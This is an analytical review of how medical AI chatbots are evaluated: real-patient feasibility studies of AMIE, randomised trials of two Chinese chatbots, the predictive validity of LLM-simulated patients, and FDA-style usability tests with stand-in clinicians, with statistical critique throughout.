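Patients gave AMIE lower marks than physicians did on all four criteria that both groups rated, including empathy and understanding the patient's concerns. Their marks also tended to be lower than those of actors in the earlier studies. Fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. An actor has no reason to worry about confidentiality, because the medical history is invented. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the lower marks may reflect a fundamental limitation of testing with actors.

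Patients' general attitudes towards AI improved after the chat with AMIE. But they filled in the second questionnaire after a physician had gone over the conversation with them, and the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether AMIE or the physician caused the improvement.

The study could not test how AMIE handles an emergency because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. AMIE sent none of the participants to emergency care. Screening won't catch everyone in ordinary use. Two patients' sessions ended because they wanted to discuss excluded concerns, and both had booked for a different reason.

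The study also could not show whether AMIE improved care. In Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) say the study supports no quantitative claim about AMIE's efficacy compared with the usual workflow, because it had no controlled comparison.

### Zero safety stops in 100 conversations

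The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat. To find out how reassuring this is, let p be the true probability that a conversation needs stopping. The probability of seeing no stops in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with zero stops, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

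This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 conversations, it gives a limit of about 3%. If all 1,452 urgent-care visits had begun with a chat, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 stops in eight months. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

The change of model weakens the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about half of the conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash the rest, so the limit for either model alone is about 6%. Brodeur and colleagues expected the switch to make little difference to performance, which is plausible, but 50 conversations per model are too few to confirm it. The limits also apply only to patients like those in the study, who were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients and knew that a physician was watching.

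Stops are also a narrow measure of safety. On three occasions the supervising physician spoke up without stopping the chat. The physician once asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, once explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and once corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. If these count as moments when a patient needed a human, the rate is 3% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 8.5%).

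Brodeur and colleagues conclude that this use of AMIE "is safe and feasible." Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that it is safe enough to keep testing with a physician watching. It can't support removing the physician, who was present throughout and could correct mistakes before the patient acted on them.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two groups were the same. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result may mean only that the study had too few patients.

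To show equivalence, researchers choose a margin before collecting the data. The margin is the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. Once they have the data, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin in both directions. Non-inferiority, which the MASAI trial tested in breast screening, only requires the interval to show that the new method is not worse by more than the margin.

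Brodeur and colleagues set no such margin when they compared AMIE with the providers, and described the two as having "similar" overall quality. They also adjusted for making five comparisons by multiplying each p-value by five. If the published value of 0.1 for the appropriateness of plans is the adjusted one, the original was about 0.02, which would be significant without the adjustment. The adjustment is a sensible guard against finding differences that don't exist, but it also makes it easier to find no significant difference, which is the welcome result here.

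The claims from the actor studies are stronger but rest on the same kind of evidence. Tu and colleagues call AMIE "non-inferior" on the few measures where they found no significant difference, and Liévin and colleagues use the term for its management plans as a whole. The statistical methods in both papers test for differences and specify no non-inferiority margin.

For example, in the study by Liévin and colleagues, at the third visit AMIE avoided inappropriate tests in 88% of cases and physicians in 90%, with a p-value of 0.841. Treating the two sets of 100 results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 11 percentage points worse for AMIE to 7 points better. The same cases appear in both sets, so the exact interval would differ somewhat. AMIE would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 15 points but fail one with a margin of 5.

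This objection is weak where AMIE scored much higher than the physicians, as it did on the overall appropriateness of its plans. It matters where the scores were close, including on some measures of safety.

### Chatbots that went on to randomised trials

Google plans larger controlled studies of AMIE, but no results from a randomised trial in a clinic appear to have been published. Two Chinese chatbots have been through randomised trials, which their developers ran after first testing them on software patients rather than actors.

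PreA questions patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes a report for the specialist. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, created 600 virtual patients, using half to refine the chatbot and half to compare two versions of it. They designed one version with patients and health workers, and gave the other additional training on recordings of local consultations. Experts rated the first version's diagnoses 4.67 on average on a five-point scale, and the second's 2.47. Only the first version went into the trial, so the trial couldn't check whether the ranking holds with real patients.

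The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or went straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it, a reduction of 76 seconds. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's report than reading the control group's, which gave only age and sex. The net saving for specialists was therefore about 65 seconds per patient, while patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot.

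The virtual patients could not have predicted this saving, because no specialist saw them. The quality of PreA's reports is easier to compare, since experts rated it in both settings:

| Part of the report | Virtual patients | Trial patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History | 4.56 | 4.73 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 4.49 |
| Tests | 4.23 | 4.55 |

The scores are close, which suggests that testing with virtual patients predicted the quality of the reports fairly well. But the trial figures leave out the 3% to 6% of cases in which PreA and the specialist disagreed, and those probably include PreA's worst reports.

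Tao and colleagues also conclude that PreA works equally well without staff, because outcomes did not differ significantly between patients who had help and those who didn't. This reasoning has the flaw described above, but the trial was large enough to make the conclusion defensible for consultation time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 18 seconds shorter without help to 15 seconds longer. A hospital that regards 20 seconds as trivial could reasonably treat consultation times with and without help as equivalent.

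The second chatbot, P&P Care, gives health advice in communities with few doctors. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether short video lessons on using the chatbot would help people recognise their own health needs. With virtual patients, the lessons raised the average awareness score by 1.25 points. In a randomised trial with 2,113 people, the average was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a gain of 0.61. The simulation correctly predicted that the lessons would help, but its estimate of the benefit was about twice as large as the trial's. Both groups used the chatbot, so the trial did not test whether the chatbot is better than ordinary care.

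The average gain was twice as large among people aged 40 or over (0.76 points) as among younger people (0.38). The researchers could not monitor whether participants did the lessons. Some may have skipped them, which could explain part of the gap between the simulated benefit and the real one.

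## Language models as patients: how they are built and whether they predict people

The virtual patients in the P&P Care study overstated the benefit of the video lessons, but one comparison isn't enough to estimate how large such errors usually are. How far simulated patients can be trusted depends largely on how developers build them and whether anyone has checked their results against those from real people.

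### Building a simulated patient

Developers start with a case file of the patient's age, symptoms, history and medicines, which the chatbot under test never sees. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 such files, compiled from a synthetic dataset and from real emergency-department records. It withholds the diagnosis even from the model that plays the patient, because real patients don't know it either. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) generates its files from the health records of a large US research programme. Each file has about 8 clinical facts, compared with about 99 in a typical record. The shorter file is closer to what a patient brings up in one visit, but it leaves out most of the irrelevant history that a chatbot might have to sort through.

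A model that has the patient's whole file may recite it, so developers add rules about disclosure. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), the simulated patient answers a question if the notes contain the answer, says "don't know" if the notes can't settle it, and says "No" if asked about a symptom the notes don't mention. Answering "No" keeps the simulated patient consistent, but it treats an unrecorded symptom as absent, when the real patient may have had a fever that nobody wrote down.

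The persona determines how the patient talks. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that prepare patients to leave hospital, varies personality, education, health literacy and recall. Mansouri and colleagues use six settings, each ranging from 0 to 4, including memory, emotional state and reluctance to admit something embarrassing. In Shawon and colleagues' study, a patient with high health literacy says "I'm on fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily," while one with limited literacy mentions "my morning pill you know, the one for my nerves."

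Telling a model to act confused can lead it to make things up, so Mansouri and colleagues check every reply before the chatbot receives it. Their software splits the reply into medical claims, looks up each one in a database of medical terms, and compares it with the case file. For example, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes if the file lists such a drug, while "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the patient doesn't have diabetes. When a reply fails, the model has up to two attempts to rewrite it.

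Shawon and colleagues measured these errors after the conversations. Their automated judge rated 96.6% of 8,210 medical statements accurate, which sounds reassuring until one considers how many statements a conversation contains. With about 16 statements in each and independent errors, the share of conversations with at least one error would be

1 − 0.966^16 ≈ 0.43.

The errors may be concentrated in fewer conversations than that, and many were trivial, such as mentioning ibuprofen when it wasn't in the patient's file. Still, anyone who finds a chatbot failure in a simulated conversation has to check that the patient got the facts right.

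The stopping rule, which determines when a simulated conversation ends, can affect the chatbot's score. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing triage chatbots on WhatsApp, allows the simulated user up to ten turns and ends the conversation sooner if the chatbot hands over to a clinician or the user has no more questions. A thorough chatbot may run out of turns before it gives any advice, and a simulated user who is easily satisfied may leave before asking the question that would have exposed a mistake.

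Finally, a scorer compares the outcome with the case file. The scorer is often another language model, which also needs testing. Shawon and colleagues tested theirs by replacing some terms with similar ones that have different meanings, such as "hypertension" with "prehypertension." Agreement between the model and human annotators, measured as kappa, was 0.78 over all statements but only 0.24 on the altered ones. Agreement between the two human annotators on the altered statements was only slightly higher, at 0.30.

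### One case file, two patients

The replies below are invented examples from two simulated patients, one cooperative and one vague. Both have the same case file, that of the man discussed earlier who has a blood clot in his lung but blames his asthma.

| Fact in the case file | What the chatbot asks about | Cooperative patient | Vague patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breathlessness began suddenly on Tuesday | When it started | "Tuesday morning, all of a sudden." | "Few days ago? It's probably my asthma." |
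| The inhaler has not helped | Use of the inhaler | "I've tried it several times and it does nothing." | "Yeah, I've been using it." |
| Nine-hour flight last week | Anything unusual lately | "I had a nine-hour flight last week." | "Not really, just busy with work." |
| Sore right calf | Other symptoms | "My right calf hurts." | "It's mainly the breathing." |

The vague patient adds no false symptoms, but his answers fit asthma well enough that a chatbot could easily settle on that diagnosis. If it asked directly whether he had been on a long flight, the disclosure rules would make him say yes. He therefore tests whether the chatbot asks the right questions, while the cooperative patient mostly tests how it uses the answers. Asking the right questions matters a great deal in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which doctors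 reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after only reading the referral letter and taking a history.

Mansouri and colleagues measured how difficult simulated patients affect seven open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. They gave each patient two communication problems of mild to fairly severe intensity. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. Smaller models lost more accuracy than larger ones.

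The size of the drop depends on the settings. A single communication problem lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, and the researchers used two because a third began to make the short replies unrealistic. They didn't base the mix on how often real patients have each problem, so the drop of 15 to 25 points measures the models' sensitivity to these problems and doesn't predict their accuracy in use. Some of the loss may also come from the simulator, because the share of facts it kept intact fell from 99.6% to 93.3% when the researchers raised both problems from none to fairly severe.

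### Whether the conversations look real

Developers usually validate a simulator by checking its realism, or whether its conversations resemble real ones. Realism differs from predictive validity, which is whether a chatbot's results with simulated patients predict its results with people.

Some checks test whether a simulated patient follows its assigned profile, but not whether it is realistic. For *TherapyGym* (2026), a human annotator read 40 simulated conversations and matched every one to the right patient profile from a choice of ten. The model had clearly followed its instructions, but exaggerated portrayals would also be easy to match.

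Doctors often disagree about which simulated patients seem realistic. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two simulators in 41 dialogues. They preferred the newer simulator in 46% of cases and the older one in 24%, and rated the rest as comparable. Their agreement score was 0.06, barely better than chance. It rose to 0.48 when the researchers counted only definite judgements in areas where the physicians felt confident. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the limits of each physician's specialty. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves little evidence for the preference.

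In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that users vary widely in how they communicate and express emotion. They then built a simulator that handles the clinical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time.

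If half the conversations were simulated, guessing would give 50%. Suppose the graders recognised a fraction d of the conversations and guessed the rest. Then

d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.55, so d = 0.10.

In other words, the graders could really tell the difference in about one conversation in ten. That is impressive realism, but it does not establish predictive validity, because a grader who sees one conversation at a time can't detect that a behavior is too common or too rare across all of them. If 40 in 100 real patients with a blood clot would fail to mention the flight, but only 5 in 100 simulated patients did, the chatbot's score would be far too high even if every simulated conversation looked genuine. A simulator with stilted language could predict the score better if it left out the flight 40% of the time.

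Matos and colleagues also used five personas and 1,164 clinician-graded cases to test how four LLMs judge urgency. They found that communication style can significantly alter the triage result. An unrealistic mix of simulated patients would affect this finding less, because it concerns how a model responds to each style, not how common each style is. Most of the team works at Verily Health, whose assistant, Verily Me, is one of the consumer products the paper lists.

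Comparing whole sets of conversations can reveal problems that graders miss. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared human speakers with simulated patients with depression, using seven LLMs and two ways of building the patient. At each of the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human speakers' messages were still repetitive and stuck on the problem. The simulated patients moved on quickly from about the third turn, and their mood rose steadily from negative to positive. They also talked at greater length and varied less from one another. How the patient was built could affect the match with humans more than model size did.

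A therapy chatbot tested on such patients could get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. Hoang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced the model that played the counsellor, so the counsellor is less likely to be the cause. However, their human conversations came from crowd workers and actors, who might differ from people in treatment.

Short replies and hesitation are also hard for language models to reproduce. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* compared ten LLMs with actors, who averaged 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 and an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, averaged nearly 90. All ten used too few interjections and fillers such as "um," and kept closer to the doctor's last question than the actors did. No model was the most human-like on every measure.

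### The Oxford comparison

To test whether simulated users predict how people will do, researchers have to run the same chatbots on the same tasks with both. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison from the Oxford study.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that might begin at home, including gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, chosen from five levels ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. The researchers combined the four lists and counted an answer as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

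Researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups consulted an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

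The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs and later replaced the human participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. They ran each scenario ten times with each of the three LLMs, 300 simulated conversations in total. The control group's 47% in the table comes from a report by The Decoder, a technology news site.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
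| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with an LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with an LLM | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | 47% | No significant difference from people with an LLM |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher for people without an LLM (the control group) than for people with one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

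The transcripts help show where the errors arose. A relevant condition came up in 66% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67% with Llama 3 and 73% with Command R+. So roughly a quarter of cases went wrong because the LLM never mentioned a relevant condition that it would have identified from the full scenario. In a larger share, the LLM mentioned one but the person left it out of the final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the person added more symptoms later. Small omissions could change the advice. Two people with the brain-bleed scenario both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

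People also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The LLMs offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 39% of the conditions in people's final answers. People therefore picked out relevant conditions only slightly better than if they had chosen from the LLM's suggestions at random.

### How badly the simulated users predicted people

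The simulated users did better than real users on both measures, by at least 26 percentage points on identifying conditions and 13 on choosing a course of action. On the course of action, they averaged almost the same as the LLMs alone. A developer who ran this simulation would have learned little about how a person's involvement affects the results.

A simulation whose scores are too high could still be useful if it identified the scenarios on which people would do worst. Bean and colleagues tested this by plotting people's accuracy on each scenario against the simulated users' accuracy and fitting a straight line for each LLM. A slope of 1 would mean that people's accuracy rises by one point for each extra point in the simulation, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulation doesn't help predict how people's accuracy varies between scenarios.

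| LLM | Slope for the course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For conditions, the simulation was useless for predicting people's results. The simulated conversations were less accurate than the LLMs alone, but apparently on different scenarios from those where people lost accuracy.

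Bean and colleagues call the relationship for the course of action weak, which may be slightly harsh. In 26 of the 30 combinations of LLM and scenario, the ten simulated users were either all right or all wrong, so a slope of 0.33 means that people scored about 33 percentage points higher on the scenarios that every simulated user got right than on those that every simulated user got wrong. A difference that large would be a helpful hint about which scenarios are hard, but each regression line is fitted to only ten scenarios, and the estimates are so uncertain that the true slope for GPT-4o could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

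The all-or-nothing results also show how little the simulated users differed from one another. Ten such runs of a scenario carry much less information than ten independent ones, as with the 16 variants of each vignette in the ChatGPT Health test. If the 300 conversations carry only as much information as about 30 independent ones, the margin of error around the simulated 57.3% for new scenarios of this kind is nearer 18 points than the published 5.6, and running each scenario a thousand times wouldn't narrow it.

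Exam questions were no better at predicting people's results. The researchers took 236 questions from MedQA, a standard set of licensing-exam questions, that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The LLMs scored higher on these questions than people did on the course of action in 26 of 30 combinations, and higher than people did on conditions in all 30. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases an LLM scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Some of the scatter is probably noise, since only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered the brain bleed.

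### What the Oxford study leaves open

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compares testing AI systems with real users to running clinical trials of new medicines. The comparison is fair as a recommendation, but the study's own participants were role-players rather than patients. They were well enough to take an online survey for £2.25, and they acted out an illness they had read about. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has a strong reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened or unwell to ask them properly. The study showed that the simulation failed to predict role-players, but it did not test whether the simulation would predict patients better or worse.

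The scoring may also exaggerate the drop in naming conditions. People listed 1.33 conditions on average, and one match was enough, so an LLM that lists five has more chances to match than a person who lists one. The course-of-action scores don't have this problem because everyone had to choose a single level, and the gap between LLMs and people was much smaller there.

All three LLMs date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models may ask better questions and explain the answer more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect them to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would too. One reason for caution is that people using the 2024 LLMs were worse than the control group at naming conditions, even though those LLMs nearly always named one when they worked alone.

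The simulator was also basic. Its prompt told GPT-4o that it was a patient without medical knowledge and should use lay language, keep its messages fairly short and not invent symptoms. The prompt didn't tell it to forget or withhold anything, or to misunderstand the advice. Because the prompt closely followed one that other researchers had used to test medical LLMs, the result counts against that common method. A simulator like the one from Matos and colleagues might still predict people better. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison using newer LLMs or a more elaborate simulator.

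### Two comparisons from customer service

Two studies outside medicine used newer simulators and many more tasks. Both are based on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Their results may not carry over to health.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators gave too much information at the start and rarely complained. Of GPT-4o's turns, 49% were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's turns.

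More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, so it is risky to assume that the problem in the Oxford study will disappear as models improve. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by giving it a persona based on what they had learned about real customers. In a test on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the forecasts of the agent's success became less accurate. They stress that this was a small first attempt. It is still a reason for caution with medical simulators that have many adjustable settings, because making a simulated patient more difficult does not necessarily make the results more accurate.

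Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shopping tasks. They grouped the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated users and calculated the average size of the error:

error = Σ wᵢ × |human success rate − simulated success rate|,

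where i stands for a difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. The error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was also larger for Indians (18.9) than for speakers of Standard American English (13.0).

The researchers chose three tasks at each of six simulated success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was about right on average for the first group but overestimated success by more than 10 percentage points for the second.

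Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation underestimates the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. But each task was assigned to a level based on only five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the bottom level were probably easier than they looked. That could explain part of the underestimate, but not the difference between dialects, because both groups did tasks from the same pool.

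The choice of simulator also mattered. With the agent unchanged, success rates ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the customer. Results varied less in *MedRoundsQA*, where diagnostic accuracy changed by no more than 2 points between patient models, perhaps because its disclosure rules left the models less freedom. Agreement between simulators suggests that the choice of model matters little, but they could all be wrong about people in the same way. Checking for this requires human data, which researchers can also use to correct simulated results statistically.

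### Finding failures

Like vignettes, simulated patients are more trustworthy for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. One conversation that a real patient could plausibly have is enough to show that a chatbot can give dangerous advice.

Simulated patients still need to be plausible. *SimAI* (2026) uses simulated psychiatric patients to provoke harmful answers, such as agreement with a delusion, and warns that its safety findings depend on how valid the simulator is. A clinician can often judge from the transcript whether a patient might say such things. *SIM-UT* makes this review easier because clinicians can run the tests themselves, using only the chatbot's WhatsApp number. Its simulated users reveal their symptoms gradually and typically play down or dispute any risk the chatbot raises, so clinicians can see whether the chatbot gives in.

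The antidepressant study by Shawon and colleagues is a good example of a failure that developers can trace to its cause. The decision aid it tested asks about a person's illness and medicines, then recommends an antidepressant. The aid has to translate phrases like "my morning pill" into standard medical terms. A search produces several candidate terms, a language model picks one, and the aid discards the rest before recommending a drug.

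The researchers combined each of 60 medical profiles with five ways of speaking, three of which represented levels of health literacy. The aid picked the right term 47.6% of the time for patients with limited literacy and 81.9% of the time for those with proficient literacy. Its recommendations also became less accurate as literacy fell. Because the medical facts were the same at each level, the difference must come largely from how the patients expressed them. This effect would be hard to isolate in a human study, because people with limited literacy also tend to differ in their health and treatment. The result also suggests fixes for the aid, such as asking a follow-up question when two candidate terms fit about equally well.

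The researchers recruited no real patients, so the 47.6% is not an estimate of how the aid would perform with them. The simulated patient has instructions to stay vague, whereas a real person who mentions a pill for nerves may be able to fetch the bottle and read out the label. GPT-4.1 powered both the simulated patient and the aid, which could make each unusually good at interpreting the other's messages.

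If developers repair the fault by adjusting the aid until simulated patients with limited health literacy do as well as the others, the aid might only have become better at interpreting GPT-4.1's imitation of how such people talk. Asking a few dozen real people with limited health literacy to describe their own medicines would test the repair better than another 500 simulated conversations.

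## Usability tests with experts in place of the intended providers

Many medical AI systems advise a nurse or doctor rather than a patient, so their benefit depends on how the clinician uses the advice. Developers study this with simulated-use tests, but the results depend heavily on who takes part, and the participants are often not the intended users.

### How a simulated-use test works

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some AI software, before companies can sell them. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends a way to test whether people can use a device safely. Most of the examples concern equipment such as infusion pumps.

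Developers first describe the intended users, the places where they work and every part of the tool they will see or touch. They then list the tasks and mark as critical any that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For a triage tool, critical tasks would include reading the level of urgency but not changing the text size.

Next, the testers recreate working conditions that could affect performance, such as dim light, competing alarms or interruptions. Participants receive the same training as real users, then take a break of an hour or more to allow for some forgetting. They work through the scenarios without help while observers record use errors and close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it before it does harm.

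In an interview after the test, participants answer open questions about the device as a whole and then about each error. In one of FDA's invented examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Observers can't tell why until the participants explain that the options on the screen confused them. Two others, who made no mistake, report the same confusion. The developers redesign the screen and test it again.

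Tests during development, which FDA calls formative evaluations, help developers improve the design. They can be informal and use a mock-up, and participants may think aloud as they work. Company employees may take part, though FDA warns that the results can be misleading if the employees differ from the intended users, already know the device or hesitate to give honest opinions of it.

Validation comes at the end and has stricter rules. Participants must represent the intended users, perform every critical task and use the final design. They don't think aloud, because people don't do that at work. The company's own employees can take part only in rare cases. If participants make serious errors, the company must show with new test data that its fix works, even if the fix is only better instructions or more training.

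This framework fits AI advice imperfectly. The 2016 guidance defines a use error partly as something the manufacturer did not expect the user to do. A nurse who follows wrong advice may be doing exactly what the manufacturer expected, so observers might not record an error. Developers can avoid this by including recognition of wrong advice as a critical task.

### What 15 participants can find

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use it. A tool for both doctors and patients would therefore need at least 30 participants. Participants should normally live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ elsewhere.

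The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the core expectations, including tests with representative users from each group, are unchanged. Research Collective, a human-factors firm, says the main changes are updated definitions and a shorter section on documentation.

A simple formula shows what a group of 15 can reveal. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is

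1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 15 participants, testers have a 79% chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% of users, but only a 14% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 participants for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer problem.

The formula assumes that every participant has the same chance of meeting the problem, that one person's experience doesn't affect another's, and that observers recognise the problem when it happens. Applying it to several problems at once also requires those problems to be independent, and often they aren't. For example, a user who gets stuck on the login screen will never reach the confusing dose menu. FDA says that none of the usual assumptions reflects the real world and instead bases its minimum partly on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner. Sixty people used the same software, and random samples of 15 of them found 97% of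 the known problems on average.

The known problems were presumably ones that the 60 people had revealed, and a problem that affects 1% of users would have had only a 45% chance of appearing in a group of that size. Fifteen people are probably enough to find most common design faults, which is the purpose FDA gives for the test, but too few to show that a dangerous error is rare.

### What changes with a stand-in

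A stand-in provider may be a specialist who replaces a frontline worker, a colleague of the developers who attends a walkthrough, or someone from the right profession who treats a simulated patient. When experts grade care without using the tool, their grades stand in for patient outcomes instead. The table describes typical differences from real use.

| | Specialist | Colleague or informatician | Right profession, mock consultation |
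| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge that catches errors | More than the intended user has | Knows the software's weak points, but perhaps not the daily clinical work | About right |
| Time pressure | Usually low | Almost none | Low, unless the testers create it |
| Responsibility | No patient to harm | No decision to make | No patient to harm |
| Familiarity | Knows the disease well | Often knows the product or similar ones | Often a first use, after brief training |
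| Willingness to criticise | Fairly high if independent | Lower if the project belongs to a colleague or employer | Mixed, since volunteers may already like the technology |

### A specialist in place of a frontline worker

Take the earlier example of a tool for village nurses that a company tests with hospital specialists. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in 4% of cases. Specialists catch 90% of these errors and clinic nurses catch 40%, so the tool misleads specialists in 0.4% of cases and nurses in 2.4%. If 15 specialists work through ten cases each, the chance that none of them follows dangerous advice is

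0.996^150 ≈ 0.55.

With 15 nurses, the chance is about 3%. The rates are invented, but they show that a tool could easily get a perfect result in tests with specialists and still mislead nurses in about one in 40 cases.

Direct comparisons of experts and less expert users on the same medical AI tool are hard to find. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, report one for a system for detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that changes the lining of the gullet. In their study, 4 expert and 18 non-expert endoscopists assessed 96 videos. Each participant diagnosed half the videos first without the AI and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order.

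The experts rated the system's usability at 85.6 on average and the non-experts at 73.5 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. With only four experts, the margin of error around this 12-point gap is roughly 20 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

The published counts of diagnoses before and after AI advice allow a more useful comparison:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
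| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct without AI | 71% | 68% |
| Correct with AI | 74% | 75% |
| Wrong at first, corrected after right advice | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right at first, changed after wrong advice | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

Testing only the experts would have shown an accuracy gain of about 2.5 percentage points, but the non-experts gained 7. Using experts as stand-ins can therefore also make a tool look less useful than it would be to the people who need it most.

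The experts were no better at resisting wrong advice, contrary to the assumption in the invented example. But 18 opportunities are too few to draw a firm conclusion, and the two groups were not very different. The non-experts had practised for 10 years on average and the experts for 15, a much smaller difference than between a specialist and a village nurse. The split between the groups is also uncertain, because the paper describes 4 experts and 18 non-experts, but its counts fit 6 and 16, with 47 videos per person.

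### Colleagues and informaticians in a walkthrough

In a walkthrough, developers show people the product and ask what they think. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) used this method at Johns Hopkins University. The team had built a test environment for AI that sorts the messages patients send to their clinics, flags urgent ones and drafts replies. The environment ran on 6,941 real messages without connecting to the live record system.

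The sessions lasted 30 to 60 minutes and consisted of an interface review, a demonstration and questions. The participants were two physicians who help lead the health system's information technology, three internists, one nurse who triages patient messages, and a coalition of care partners, patient advocates and technology researchers. They consistently said that wider access to the environment would be valuable. The main usability problem they identified was that opening the environment required some comfort with the Python programming language.

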